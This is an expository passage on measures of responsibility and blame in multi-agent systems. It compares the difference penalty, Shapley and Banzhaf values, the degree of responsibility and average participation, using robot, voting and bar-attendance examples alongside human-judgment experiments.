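The difference penalty comes from work at NASA in the late 1990s on controlling large numbers of learning agents. Each agent learned from its own reward, and the designer wanted this learning to improve a single overall result. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed rewarding each agent with the overall result minus what that result would have been if the agent's state had been fixed at some standard value. They called this the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what the world would have been like without him.

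Replacing the overall result with harm H gives the difference penalty:

penalty(a) = H(a, others) − H(default, others)

The second term doesn't contain a, the agent's own act. As long as the others act the same whatever the agent does, this term cancels when we compare two acts:

penalty(a) − penalty(a′) = H(a, others) − H(a′, others)

Any change in the agent's act therefore changes its penalty by exactly as much as it changes the total harm. Given what the others do, an agent that minimizes its penalty also minimizes the total harm. Wolpert and colleagues call a system "factored" if each agent's reward rises exactly when a change in that agent alone improves the overall result. This property covers only changes by one agent at a time, so it doesn't help B and C leave the corridor together.

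The same reasoning works for any subtracted term that depends only on the others, including zero. Charging every robot the full 12 units would therefore also be aligned, in this sense, with reducing the total. But an agent in a large group can't easily learn from the total. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes this as a signal-to-noise problem, in which the effects of everyone else's acts swamp the effects of the agent's own. Subtracting the second term removes much of this noise.

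The choice of default can reverse the sign of a verdict, but it matters less here. If the default were the loading dock, with its 20 units of delay, A's penalty would be 12 − 20 = −8 for parking in the corridor and 0 − 20 = −20 for driving on. The penalty for driving on is still 12 lower, so a robot in training would still learn to drive on.

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also describes a version that subtracts an average over the agent's possible acts. If parking and driving on count equally, A's average is 6 with B and C in place, so A's penalty is 6 for parking and −6 for driving on. This version is the easiest to learn from but takes more work to calculate.

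### Seven nights at a bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested their idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar when it is neither empty nor crowded. In their simulation, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights every week. A night's value to the whole group rose with attendance up to six people, then fell. Each agent used its own experience to estimate the reward for each night, and gradually shifted towards the nights that had rewarded it most.

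The researchers compared three rewards. The first gave every agent the group's total, and the second was the wonderful life utility. The third divided each night's value equally among those who attended, so the rewards always added up to the total. Everyone who attends on the same night contributes equally, so this division is also the Shapley value if we compare attending with staying away.

The equal division did worst, and the group's results deteriorated over time. The reason is clearest in a version where only one night had any value. That night was worth 7x·e^(−x/6) to the group when x people attended. A seventh person reduces its value from about 15.45 to 15.26 but receives a seventh of it, or about 2.18. Any other night would have given that person nothing, so the seventh person attends, as do many others. The wonderful life utility gives the seventh person −0.19, which is their effect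 on the group's value.

The other two rewards led to the best possible result. In the one-night version, agents rewarded with the group's total took 1,250 weeks to reach it, five times as long as with the wonderful life utility. When all seven nights were equally valuable, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long.

By week 2,000 of one run with seven equally valuable nights, agents rewarded with the wonderful life utility had split up so that six went to the bar on each of six nights and the other 132 all went on the seventh. This overcrowded that night but kept the others uncrowded. The group's average reward was 13.05, compared with 6.01 when agents were rewarded with the total and 3.25 under the equal division, when they spread evenly across the week.

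### When the others react

The argument for the difference penalty fails if the agent's act changes what the others do. Suppose again that B parks only where C has already parked, and that A is in the corridor. Whether the harm is 12 or 0 then depends on what C does.

But suppose we calculate C's penalty by moving C and leaving B where it was. If C parked, B is still blocking the corridor in the comparison, so C's penalty is 12 − 12 = 0. If C drove on, its penalty is also 0, so C has no reason to drive on.

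Wolpert and colleagues solve this by resetting everything the agent's act affects, which they call its "effect set". For C, this means moving B as well. C's penalty for parking is then 12 − 0 = 12, and its penalty for driving on is still 0. The comparison doesn't have to describe something that could have happened. The designer needs to know which later events C influences, but not how B would have behaved if C had driven on. In the bar simulation, the agents affected each other only slightly, so the researchers reset only the agent's own choice of night.

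### The degree of responsibility as a maximum

Unlike the semivalues, the degree of responsibility is not an average, but in simple cases we can calculate it from the same table of coalition worths. In these cases, each agent could only act or not act, all n agents acted, and the harm either happens or doesn't. Extra participation can bring about the harm but never prevent it, and the causal model has no variables other than the agents' acts and the harm.

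We test agent i by having a coalition S of other agents keep their actual acts and switching the remaining n − 1 − |S| agents to the default. The harm then depends on i if i is decisive for S, meaning that S causes no harm without i but does with i. Part (b) of Chockler and Halpern's condition 2 adds no further requirement here, because the agents in S are already doing what they actually did and the model has no intermediate variables to restore.

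The number of changes, k, is n − 1 − |S|, so the fewest changes give the highest value of 1/(k + 1):

degree of responsibility = max 1/(n − |S|)

where S runs over every coalition for which i is decisive. If there is none, the degree is 0.

A is decisive for {B} and {C}, which each give 1/(3 − 1) = 1/2, and for {B, C}, which gives 1/(3 − 2) = 1. A's degree is the largest of these values, 1. B is decisive only for {A}, so its degree is 1/2, and C's degree is also 1/2. In the 11–0 election, each voter is decisive for coalitions of five others, so the formula gives 1/(11 − 5) = 1/6, as before.

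A semivalue looks at the same coalitions but adds up their weights, whereas the degree of responsibility keeps only the highest number. This explains why A's degree is 1 whether it needed one smaller robot or fifty to block the corridor. The averages do change:

| Smaller robots, any one of which is enough with A | A's degree × 12 | A's Shapley value | A's Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
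| 2 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 | 12 | 11.8 | almost 12 |

The degree of responsibility is more like the difference penalty, since both give more weight to large coalitions, which are closest to what actually happened. In these yes-or-no cases, an agent's difference penalty is 12 if its degree is 1 and 0 if its degree is lower.

Game theorists have a similar measure, the "order of criticality", which Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2022) discuss in *With a little help from my friends*. An agent's order of criticality is the size of the smallest group that includes the agent, could have changed the result, and needed every member to do so. Under the assumptions above, the degree of responsibility is 1 divided by this number. A could have cleared the corridor alone, so its order is 1, while B and C needed each other, so each has order 2.

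The requirement that the group needed every member excludes agents that could not have made a difference. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio compare their approach with an earlier one by Beisbart, in which the group need only be the smallest one that contains the agent and could have changed the result. Suppose a fourth robot, D, was parked in another building. A and D together could have cleared the corridor, so D would have an order of 2 under Beisbart's approach, the same as B. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio call such an agent a free rider. D's degree of responsibility is 0, because no change to the other robots would make D decisive.

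The formula doesn't work if the causal model has intermediate variables. It uses only the table, which doesn't show whose rock hit, so it would give Billy a degree of 1/2 for the broken bottle. It can also fail if some agents didn't act, because Chockler and Halpern's contingencies can switch those agents on as well as others off.

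## Where the measures give different verdicts

The table below compares the four measures on the same cases. The harm is 12 units in every case except the two elections, where the winner's victory counts as 1.

| Case | Degree of responsibility × harm | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Difference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, either is enough | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Two agents, it takes both | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 12, 12 |
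| Robots A, B and C | 12, 6, 6 | 8, 2, 2 | 9, 3, 3 | 12, 0, 0 |
| Suzy and Billy, Suzy's rock lands first | 6, 0 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Each winning voter, 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 252/1024 | 0 |
| Each winning voter, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 1 |

### Either agent, or both together

Suppose two wide robots park in a corridor that either could block alone. Moving one would leave the corridor blocked, so the difference penalty is 0 for each. But if one had driven on, the other would have been decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, or 6 of the 12 units of harm. Suppose instead that two small robots park there and block the corridor only together. Either could have prevented the harm by driving on, so both measures assign each robot all 12 units.

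The Shapley value is 6 for each robot, whether either robot alone is enough to cause the harm or both are needed. If either is enough, the first to join adds all 12 units of harm. If both are needed, the second adds all 12. Each robot joins first in half of the orders, so its average is 6 in both cases. With only two agents, the Banzhaf value is the same average.

The Shapley value is therefore the same whether each agent could have prevented the harm alone or neither could. This doesn't matter for splitting a repair bill, because any rule that divides the whole bill and treats identical robots alike will charge them 6 each. But an engineer who wants to know whether fixing one robot would have been enough can't tell from the Shapley value.

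The Banzhaf and Shapley values differ once there is a third agent. If any one of three robots is enough to cause the harm, each gets 4 units by degree of responsibility, 4 by the Shapley value, 3 by the Banzhaf value and 0 by the difference penalty. If it takes all three, the amounts are 12, 4, 3 and 12, in the same order.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe a siege in London in 2008 in which three police marksmen shot a man. The post-mortem found that each of three wounds could have killed him by itself, so each marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the death. The man's own degree is 1, because he had aimed a shotgun at the police and, in the researchers' model, nobody would have fired otherwise. A table with only the marksmen as players would divide the whole death among them. The inquest found that the shots were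 lawful, so we can't tell from any of these numbers whether anyone did wrong.

For robots A, B and C, all four measures rank A first. A's amount is twice B's under the degree of responsibility, three times B's under the Banzhaf value and four times B's under the Shapley value. B's amount is zero under the difference penalty. The degree of responsibility gives B a larger amount relative to A than the Banzhaf and Shapley values do because B was only one change away from being decisive, while those two values are averages that also reflect how few coalitions B adds harm to.

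### Close elections and landslides

As an election gets closer, each winning vote gets a higher degree of responsibility and a higher Shapley value, but a lower Banzhaf value:

| Result | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Difference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10–1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9–2 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 8–3 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0 |
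| 7–4 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1 |

These numbers come from treating the election as a game among the people who actually voted for the winner. Supporters in the coalition keep their votes, the other supporters switch to the opponent, and the opponent's voters don't change. The winner needs six supporters in the coalition to win, whether there were eleven supporters or six.

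The Shapley value rises from 1/11 after an 11–0 win to 1/6 after a 6–5 win because fewer people share the same victory. The Banzhaf value falls. It is the chance that a supporter would be decisive if each of the other supporters had an even chance of keeping their vote. After an 11–0 win, a supporter is decisive if exactly five of the other ten keep theirs, which happens in 252 of the 1,024 possible coalitions. After a 6–5 win, all five of the others must keep theirs, which happens in only one of 32.

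But we know that all five did vote for the winner, which is why each vote was decisive. If each of the other supporters had a 90% chance of keeping their vote, a supporter's chance of being decisive would be 59% in the 6–5 election and about 0.15% in the 11–0 election. A supporter is more likely to be decisive in the 6–5 election whenever the chance of keeping a vote is above about 67%, so the reversal comes from assuming even odds.

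A political scientist measuring voting power before an election would use a different game, in which all eleven people might vote either way. Everyone's Banzhaf value would then be 252/1024 whatever the result, so we could learn nothing from it about who was responsible.

Group size can also make the measures rank two cases in opposite orders. Lagnado and colleagues compare a 6–5 vote with a 3–0 vote in a committee of three. The degree of responsibility is 1 for each winning voter in the 6–5 vote and 1/2 in the 3–0 vote. The Shapley value is 1/6 in the 6–5 vote and 1/3 in the 3–0 vote, because it divides a fixed total among the winners.

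### Whose rock landed first

The coalition worths for Suzy and Billy are the same as for the two wide robots. The bottle breaks if either of them throws, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values are 6 for each, whichever rock landed first. The difference penalty is 0 for both, even though Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

Only the degree of responsibility distinguishes between the rock throwers, and only in Chockler and Halpern's more detailed model, which has variables for whose rock hit. Chockler likewise suggests adding variables for the order of the grants when a system sends three in reply to one request and only the first should count.

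A modeller can also bring this information into the coalition table, for example by holding "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0 in every row. The worth of Billy's throw alone then falls from 12 to 0, and the other worths stay the same. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the difference penalty all become 12 for Suzy and 0 for Billy. But the table now includes a perfectly aimed rock that misses an intact bottle, and the modeller has to decide which facts to hold fixed. If the modeller also fixed "Suzy's rock hits" at 1, the bottle would break in every row and there would be nothing to divide.

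Another way is to test for actual causes first and divide the harm only among them. When this removes Billy as a player, the modeller also has to switch off his throw. If he still throws in every row, the bottle breaks without Suzy and her share is 0.

A third way is to describe the harm more precisely. Suppose the corridor was blocked for 12 minutes, at one unit of harm per minute, and C arrived a minute after A and B. Only A and B contributed to the first minute, so the Shapley value gives them half a unit each for it. Dividing the other 11 minutes as before gives totals of about 7.8 for A, 2.3 for B and 1.8 for C, which gets half a unit less than B because it arrived later.

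This works for delays, because every extra minute does some harm, but it works less well for a broken bottle or a death. Lagnado and colleagues point out that we could say the man in the siege would not have died in exactly the same way without one of the shots, but what matters to most people is that he died.

### What people say about responsibility

Experiments on human judgment give some evidence of which verdicts people would find reasonable. Lagnado and colleagues recruited 40 people online to judge contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot often enough within a time limit. Some teams needed only one contestant to succeed, some needed everyone to succeed, and some had mixed rules, such as needing two particular players and at least one of the other two to succeed.

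Before anyone had played, participants rated how critical one player was to the team's result. They then saw nine sets of results and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible that player was for each win or loss. The researchers compared these ratings with the player's "pivotality", another name for the degree of responsibility, and "criticality", or how important the player's success looked beforehand.

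Both mattered. In one set of results the team's rule stayed the same, so the player was equally critical throughout:

| Other changes needed to make the player decisive | Degree of responsibility | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 82 |
| 0 | 1 | 90 |

The ratings rose with the degree of responsibility, but much less steeply. Another set held the degree constant and varied the rule. At a degree of 1/3, the average rating was 31 for a less critical player and 54 for one whose success was essential. At a degree of 1/2, the ratings were 25 and 66.

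All four measures match participants' judgments least well for teams in which everyone failed. If one success would have been enough, every failure was decisive, so each player has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all four players had to succeed, any one failure was enough to lose, so each has a degree of only 1/4. Yet participants held a player more responsible when everyone had to succeed. The difference penalty would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it also gets the order wrong. The Shapley value is 1/4 and the Banzhaf value 1/8 under both rules, so neither predicts any difference.

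Participants seem to have thought about what the player was supposed to do. Failing is worse when your team can't win without you, even if your teammates also failed. Likewise, a robot that was supposed to keep the corridor clear might get more blame than one that just happened to be there, even though both made the same physical contribution.

Across all the results, the degree of responsibility alone correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings. Combining it with criticality raised the correlation to 0.90, but combining criticality with the plain but-for test gave 0.89. The degree of responsibility and the but-for test made very similar predictions for most of the results, so the experiment is weak evidence for the exact formula 1/(k + 1). Still, the but-for test can't explain why a player who made no difference got a rating of 48, or why the rating rose when that player came closer to making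 a difference.

### Where averages do better

Some findings favour an average, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value, over the degree of responsibility. Lagnado and colleagues describe an experiment by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) in which a team needed players 1 and 2 to succeed, along with either player 3 or player 4. When all four failed, participants blamed players 1 and 2 more than players 3 and 4. Every player's degree of responsibility is 1/3, because two teammates would have had to succeed before that player's failure became decisive. The Shapley value is 5/12 for players 1 and 2 and 1/12 for players 3 and 4, and the Banzhaf values are 3/8 and 1/8. Both averages are higher for players 1 and 2 because there are more ways for each of them to become decisive.

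Ratings also differed among decisive players. In the 2013 experiment, the average rating for a loss was 95 when it would have taken three changes to stop the player from being decisive, and 84 when it would have taken one. The players were equally critical and had a degree of responsibility of 1 in both cases. Robot A's Shapley value likewise rose with the number of smaller robots that could help it block the corridor, while its degree of responsibility stayed at 1.

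Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, tested the formula on committee votes. They showed 208 people a selection from 170 voting patterns, in committees of three or five members. Participants rated voters as more responsible the closer their votes came to being decisive, however many votes the policy needed. But decisive votes didn't all get the same ratings. Decisive supporters of a policy that passed were rated highest when it needed only one vote, and decisive opponents of a policy that failed were rated highest when it needed all five.

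In both situations, the decisive voter was the only one on that side. The Shapley value is 1 for a lone decisive voter and 1/5 when five votes were all necessary, so it fits this pattern better than the degree of responsibility, which is 1 either way. The researchers suggest another explanation, that voting against everyone else is unexpected. Participants also gave more responsibility to people who voted against their own party, which no measure based only on the vote count could predict.

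*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger project in which people rated how important and how surprising each vote was. These ratings accurately predicted judgments of responsibility in a second experiment. Importance mattered more than surprise for responsibility, but surprise mattered more when people judged how wrong a vote was.

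### Testing the Banzhaf value as an intuition

Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, looked more closely at what makes someone seem critical beforehand. Rapoport (1987) had defined a person's criticality as the probability that their contribution will be decisive. When everyone else has an even chance of contributing, this probability is the Banzhaf value, so testing Rapoport's definition also tests the Banzhaf value.

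The probability of being decisive did not predict well how critical people judged a player to be. With two players, this probability is 1/2 whether the team needs one success or two, but people rate each player as more critical when the team needs two. In the 2013 data, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.62, compared with 0.97 for the best alternatives.

In a new experiment, 40 people rated the players in teams of three on a scale from 0 to 20. One team could win only if the first player and at least one of the other two succeeded, which is also the rule for blocking the corridor. The average ratings were 19.1 for the first player and 12.7 for the second. Another team won if either the first player or both of the others succeeded, which is the rule for keeping the corridor open. The average ratings there were 17.2 and 12.0. The Banzhaf values are 3/4 and 1/4 under both rules. The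 two players ranked in the same order in people's ratings, but the ratings were much closer together than the Banzhaf values.

Gerstenberg and colleagues found that people mostly thought about wins. Their most successful model uses the chance that a player's success was decisive, given that the team won. With two players who each have an even chance of success, this is 1/3 if one success is enough and 1 if the team needs both. In a second experiment, which also varied how likely each player was to succeed, this model was the best fit for 50 of the 70 students.

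That makes it risky to apply the results to harm. A model based on the chance of being decisive for a loss did much worse, so people don't seem to treat wins and losses symmetrically. The participants were also rating how much a player mattered before the game, which is different from deciding who should answer for a blocked corridor.

### Counting changes or estimating replacements

The formula 1/(k + 1) counts how many things would have to change, but not how likely those changes were. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, propose a model based on how easily someone else could have taken a person's place. If replacement i would have stepped in with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of them would have done so is

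replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The easier a person is to replace, the less responsible they should seem. In one story, a village needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. If three other carpenters each had an even chance of being available, the ship had a 1/8 chance of failing without the carpenter who helped. That carpenter's degree of responsibility would be 1/4, or 1/(3 + 1), because all three replacements would have to be unavailable for the carpenter to be decisive.

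The new model is close to an expected difference penalty in which the other agents react. In the corridor, applying it would require estimating how likely another robot was to park in A's place if A had driven on. That likelihood is harder to find out than where the other robots actually parked, but it may matter a great deal if a dispatcher would have sent another robot.

In the first experiment, with 100 participants, people gave less responsibility to helpers who had more possible replacements, and each extra replacement made less difference than the one before. Chockler and Halpern's formula also predicts this, as Wu and Gerstenberg acknowledge. The second experiment, with another 100 people, separated the two accounts by making some replacements busier than others. A helper with four readily available replacements was rated 63 on average, and a helper whose four replacements were all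 busy was rated 70, although the number of changes the formula counts is the same for both.

This is evidence that likelihood matters, but the effect is small. In the first experiment, the best-fitting line for the ratings of craftspeople fell from 88 for someone with no replacements to about 60 for someone who would certainly have been replaced, whereas a difference penalty would fall to 0. In the second experiment, the best-fitting model for 17 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople was one that leaves out replacements and assigns equal responsibility to everyone who helped.

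### What agreement with intuition shows

Chockler writes that the degree of responsibility captures how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level", and the experiments support about that much. People usually hold someone more responsible the closer that person came to making a difference, which is a reason to use the degree of responsibility when a verdict has to make sense to a jury, a customer or a robot's operator. But the experiments don't show that a degree of 1/2 should mean half as much blame as a degree of 1, and they give even less reason to think that an agent with that degree should pay half the bill.

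Participants rated each person on a separate scale, so the ratings are not shares of a total. Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people don't just divide up a fixed amount of responsibility. A person can consistently think that two robots were both fully responsible for 12 units of damage and that each owner should pay for 6. To test the Shapley value as a way to divide costs, researchers would have to ask people to divide costs.

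Intuitions can also be mistaken. Gerstenberg and colleagues cite work by Kerr (1989) in which people thought individual contributions mattered less in larger groups, even when the experimenter had adjusted the rules so that this wasn't true. A measure that matched those judgments would reproduce the mistake. A measure that people find intuitive might still make a poor training penalty, because none of these experiments looked at how an agent would change its behaviour in response to the penalty.

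A designer also can't assume that a language model will assign responsibility as humans do. Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, asked ten language models from three companies to assign responsibility to people working together on a task. Humans based their judgments on how much effort each person made and how much they could have made. The models relied mainly on how much force each person applied, and they differed from humans more when judging failures than successes.

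## Which properties each measure has and which cannot be combined

The people in these experiments didn't divide up a fixed amount of responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fixed amount to divide.

### Is responsibility a pie?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that responsibility for an outcome is not a fixed total to be divided among the people involved. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. The first assassin did exactly what a lone assassin would have done, with the same result, so it is hard to see why the second shot should make the first assassin less responsible. Thinking that it does is called the "pie fallacy", because it treats responsibility as a pie that is cut into smaller slices when more people are involved. If Zimmerman is right, an agent's responsibility depends on the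 agent, the outcome and the connection between them, and not on how responsible anyone else is.

Zimmerman would hold each of two robots fully responsible, whether either could have blocked the corridor alone or both were needed. None of the four measures fits this view. The Shapley and Banzhaf values split the harm between the robots in both cases, and the other two measures give each robot less than the full amount if either could have blocked the corridor alone.

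One can accept Zimmerman's point about the two deadly shots but disagree about cases where the victim dies only if both bullets hit. Each shot is then only part of the cause, and each assassin may be only partly responsible. This view ranks the two cases in the opposite order from the degree of responsibility.

The usual reply is that total payments need a cap even if total responsibility doesn't. If a blocked corridor costs the victim 12 units and two owners each pay 12, the victim makes a profit of 12. A cap can also protect the agents, and Mu and Najib defend efficiency partly because it prevents any agent from bearing excess responsibility. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes a system's risk to its agents' individual actions, each compared with a safe baseline, and uses the Shapley value so that the attributions add up to the total risk.

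Still, a cap on the total protects an individual agent only weakly. B's Shapley value for the blocked corridor is 2 units, although B could not have prevented any of the harm alone. A stricter rule would also limit the share of each agent and each group to the harm that agent or group could have prevented.

### Blame for falling short

In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues define several such requirements and check which measures meet them. They consider agents that work towards a common reward over many steps. Each agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. J(π) is the total reward to expect from a joint policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The amount of blame to assign is

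Δ = J(best joint policy) − J(actual joint policy)

Agents can be to blame even without an accident if they could have done better together. For a group S, Δ_S is the improvement S could have made by switching to its best policies while everyone else kept theirs. In the corridor, Δ is 12, Δ_A is 12, Δ_B and Δ_C are 0, and Δ_{B,C} is 12.

Four of the properties are familiar from the Shapley value. Efficiency here means that the total blame is exactly Δ, and symmetry is the same as before. Invariance is the null-player condition under another name, and contribution monotonicity is the strong monotonicity in Young's theorem. The other main properties are:

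- Validity: the total blame is at most Δ.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame in total than Δ_S.
- Performance monotonicity: if the others' policies stay the same, an agent never gets more blame for a policy that makes the joint result better or no worse.

The simplest measure in the paper assigns each agent Δ_i, the improvement it could have made alone. This is the difference penalty, with the agent's best policy as the default.

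An agent's share under Mu and Najib's Shapley measure can fall when we replace an outcome with a broader one that includes it. This contradicts another kind of monotonicity that they claim for the measure. If the outcome is that robots 1 and 2 both park, each has a share of 1/2. The outcome that robot 2 parks is broader, but robot 1 has no influence over it, so robot 1's share falls to 0.

### Three properties that clash

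Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no measure can have efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity all at once. Their proof uses two agents with three actions each. We can turn it into a story about two small robots that block the corridor only if both park there. Each can also drive on, or stop in a doorway, which causes 6.6 units of delay whatever the other does:

| Harm | Robot 2 parks | Robot 2 stops in the doorway | Robot 2 drives on |
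|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 parks | 12 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Robot 1 stops in the doorway | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Robot 1 drives on | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose both robots park. Either could have prevented all the harm by driving on, so symmetry requires equal blame. Efficiency requires a total of 12, so each gets 6.
2. Now suppose robot 1 stops in the doorway instead, while robot 2 still parks. The harm falls to 6.6. Robot 2 can no longer make any difference, so invariance requires its blame to be 0. By efficiency, robot 1 gets all 6.6.
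3. Robot 1 has therefore reduced the harm from 12 to 6.6, but its blame has risen from 6 to 6.6. This violates performance monotonicity.

Robot 1's move prevented 5.4 units of harm, but it also removed robot 2's share of the blame, which had been 6.

In fact, the contradiction doesn't need symmetry. If robot 2 had moved to the doorway while robot 1 parked, robot 2 would have got 6.6 by the same reasoning. Performance monotonicity therefore requires each robot to get at least 6.6 when both park, which makes at least 13.2 for 12 units of harm. The clash is between efficiency, invariance and performance monotonicity, and giving up any one of the three is enough to avoid it:

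| Measure | What it gives up | Robot 1's blame if both park | Robot 1's blame if it moves to the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference penalty | Efficiency | 12 | 6.6 |
| Equal split of the total | Invariance | 6 | 3.3 |
| Shapley value | Performance monotonicity | 6 | 6.6 |

An equal split never rewards an agent for making the result worse, but it also charges a robot that was parked in another building.

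A similar argument shows that the difference penalty is the only semivalue with performance monotonicity. Suppose it takes all n robots to block the corridor, which causes 12 units of delay, and a semivalue gives weight w to the coalition of everyone else. Each robot's charge is then 12w. If one robot instead stops in the doorway, causing h units of delay whatever the others do, its charge is h. Every semivalue except the difference penalty has w less than 1, so we can choose an h between 12w and 12. The robot's charge then rises even though the harm falls.

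For the Shapley value, this problem gets worse in larger groups. If it took 100 robots to block the corridor, each would be assigned 0.12 of the 12 units of harm. If one of them instead caused a delay of 1 unit in the doorway, the total harm would fall from 12 to 1, but the amount assigned to that robot would rise from 0.12 to 1.

Performance monotonicity also has a consequence that many people would reject. With A and C parked, the harm is 12 whether B parks or drives on, so a measure with this property can't give B a larger share for parking than for driving on. Invariance requires B's share to be zero if it drives on, so it must also be zero if B parks. By the same reasoning, each of the 100 fishermen has a share of zero. Applying the property only when an agent makes the result strictly better would avoid this, but the contradiction would remain, because robot 1 did make the result strictly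 better by moving to the doorway.

### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. It considers every possible group of agents, works out how much each group could have improved the result, and divides that amount equally among the group's pivotal members. An agent is pivotal if it would add to what at least one group could have improved. The agent's blame is its average share over all the groups:

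βᵢ = Σ [1 / (2ⁿ − 1)] · [cᵢ / (1 + number of pivotal agents in S)] · Δ_{S ∪ {i}}

Here S runs over the groups that don't include i, and cᵢ is 1 if agent i is pivotal and 0 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ − 1 groups with at least one member, which makes seven in the corridor:

| Group | Harm it could have prevented | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
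| A, B | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 8.6 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The total equals the average amount that a group could have improved, a property the paper calls average efficiency. It never exceeds Δ, because no group could have done better than all the agents together.

Average participation also satisfies symmetry, invariance and a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies only if the change of policy leaves the same agents pivotal. The paper proves that it is the only measure that satisfies average efficiency, symmetry, invariance and two further conditions, which also compare only cases with the same pivotal agents. One requires that an agent's blame doesn't fall if every group containing it could have improved the result by at least as much as before. The other requires that if these possible improvements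 grow more for one pivotal agent's groups than for another's, the first agent's blame rises by at least as much as the second's.

The weaker property applies only when the pivotal agents stay the same. This is a serious weakness because it excludes the move that caused the contradiction, since robot 2 stops being pivotal when robot 1 moves to the doorway. With a doorway delay of 6.6, average participation happens to give the right incentive, as robot 1's blame falls from 6 to 4.4. But with a delay of 10, robot 1's blame would rise from 6 to about 6.7, even though the move would still reduce the harm.

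Average participation can also leave most of the harm unassigned. If either of two robots could have blocked the corridor alone, each gets 2 units, because preventing the harm required both of them. The 100 fishermen get almost nothing, because at least 91 of them would have had to stop to prevent the harm, and very few possible groups are that large.

The paper also considers max-efficient rationality, which assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more harm than it could have prevented. In the corridor example, this measure gives A 12 units of blame and the others 0. If two robots are both needed to block the corridor, the measure allows any division of the 12 units between them, so it needs a tie-breaking rule and doesn't guarantee symmetry.

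### An agent that corrects another

One test of performance monotonicity used a simulated grid of 64 cells. One agent steers towards a goal worth 1 point, and some cells on the way carry penalties of up to 0.5. The agent sometimes makes mistakes because it ignores these penalties. A second agent, the supervisor, can replace any move with the best one, but each override deducts 0.05 points.

The supervisor uses a model of the steering agent to decide when to override. The researchers varied the steering agent's reliability in this model but kept its real reliability fixed. The supervisor performs best when the model is correct, so performance monotonicity requires the supervisor's blame to be lowest in that case. The difference measure and average participation met this requirement, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values, which are identical for two agents, didn't.

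The formula shows why. With two agents, half of the supervisor's Shapley value depends on how much it could have improved the result alone. The other half depends on how far the result would fall short if the steering agent were perfect and the supervisor kept its policy:

β = ½ · Δ_supervisor + ½ · (Δ − Δ_steering)

A perfect steering agent would never need correcting, so every override would waste 0.05. The supervisor can therefore reduce the second half of its blame by overriding less often, even if the real steering agent needs correcting.

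### When several agents have to change

In the other experiment, four agents move through a graph and choose the upper or lower path at each step. Their choices have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. They gain a point if the total weight of those choosing the lower path reaches a threshold, and lose one if not. The threshold is set at 1, 7, 9 or 10, so success takes at least one, two, three or four agents, respectively. All four always choose the upper path, so they lose a point every time.

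We can calculate the total blame under each measure from these settings. The table scales the avoidable loss to 12 and adds the degree of responsibility, which the experiment did not include:

| Fewest agents who must change | Degree of responsibility × harm | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Difference measure | Average participation | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 12 | 6 | 48 | 12 | 12 |
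| 2 | 20 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

If any one agent could have fixed the problem, the difference measure assigns each of them the full 12. If fixing it takes two agents, the measure assigns them all zero, because no agent could have improved the result alone. In that case the Banzhaf value assigns too much blame in total. In order of increasing weight, the agents get 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5, which add up to 15, while their Shapley values of 1, 1, 3 and 7 add up to 12.

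The Shapley total is 12 in every row, as efficiency requires. The difference measure shows whether one agent could have solved the problem, but not whether it would have taken two agents or four. The degree of responsibility does show this, because its highest values in the four rows are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

### When nobody knows the policies exactly

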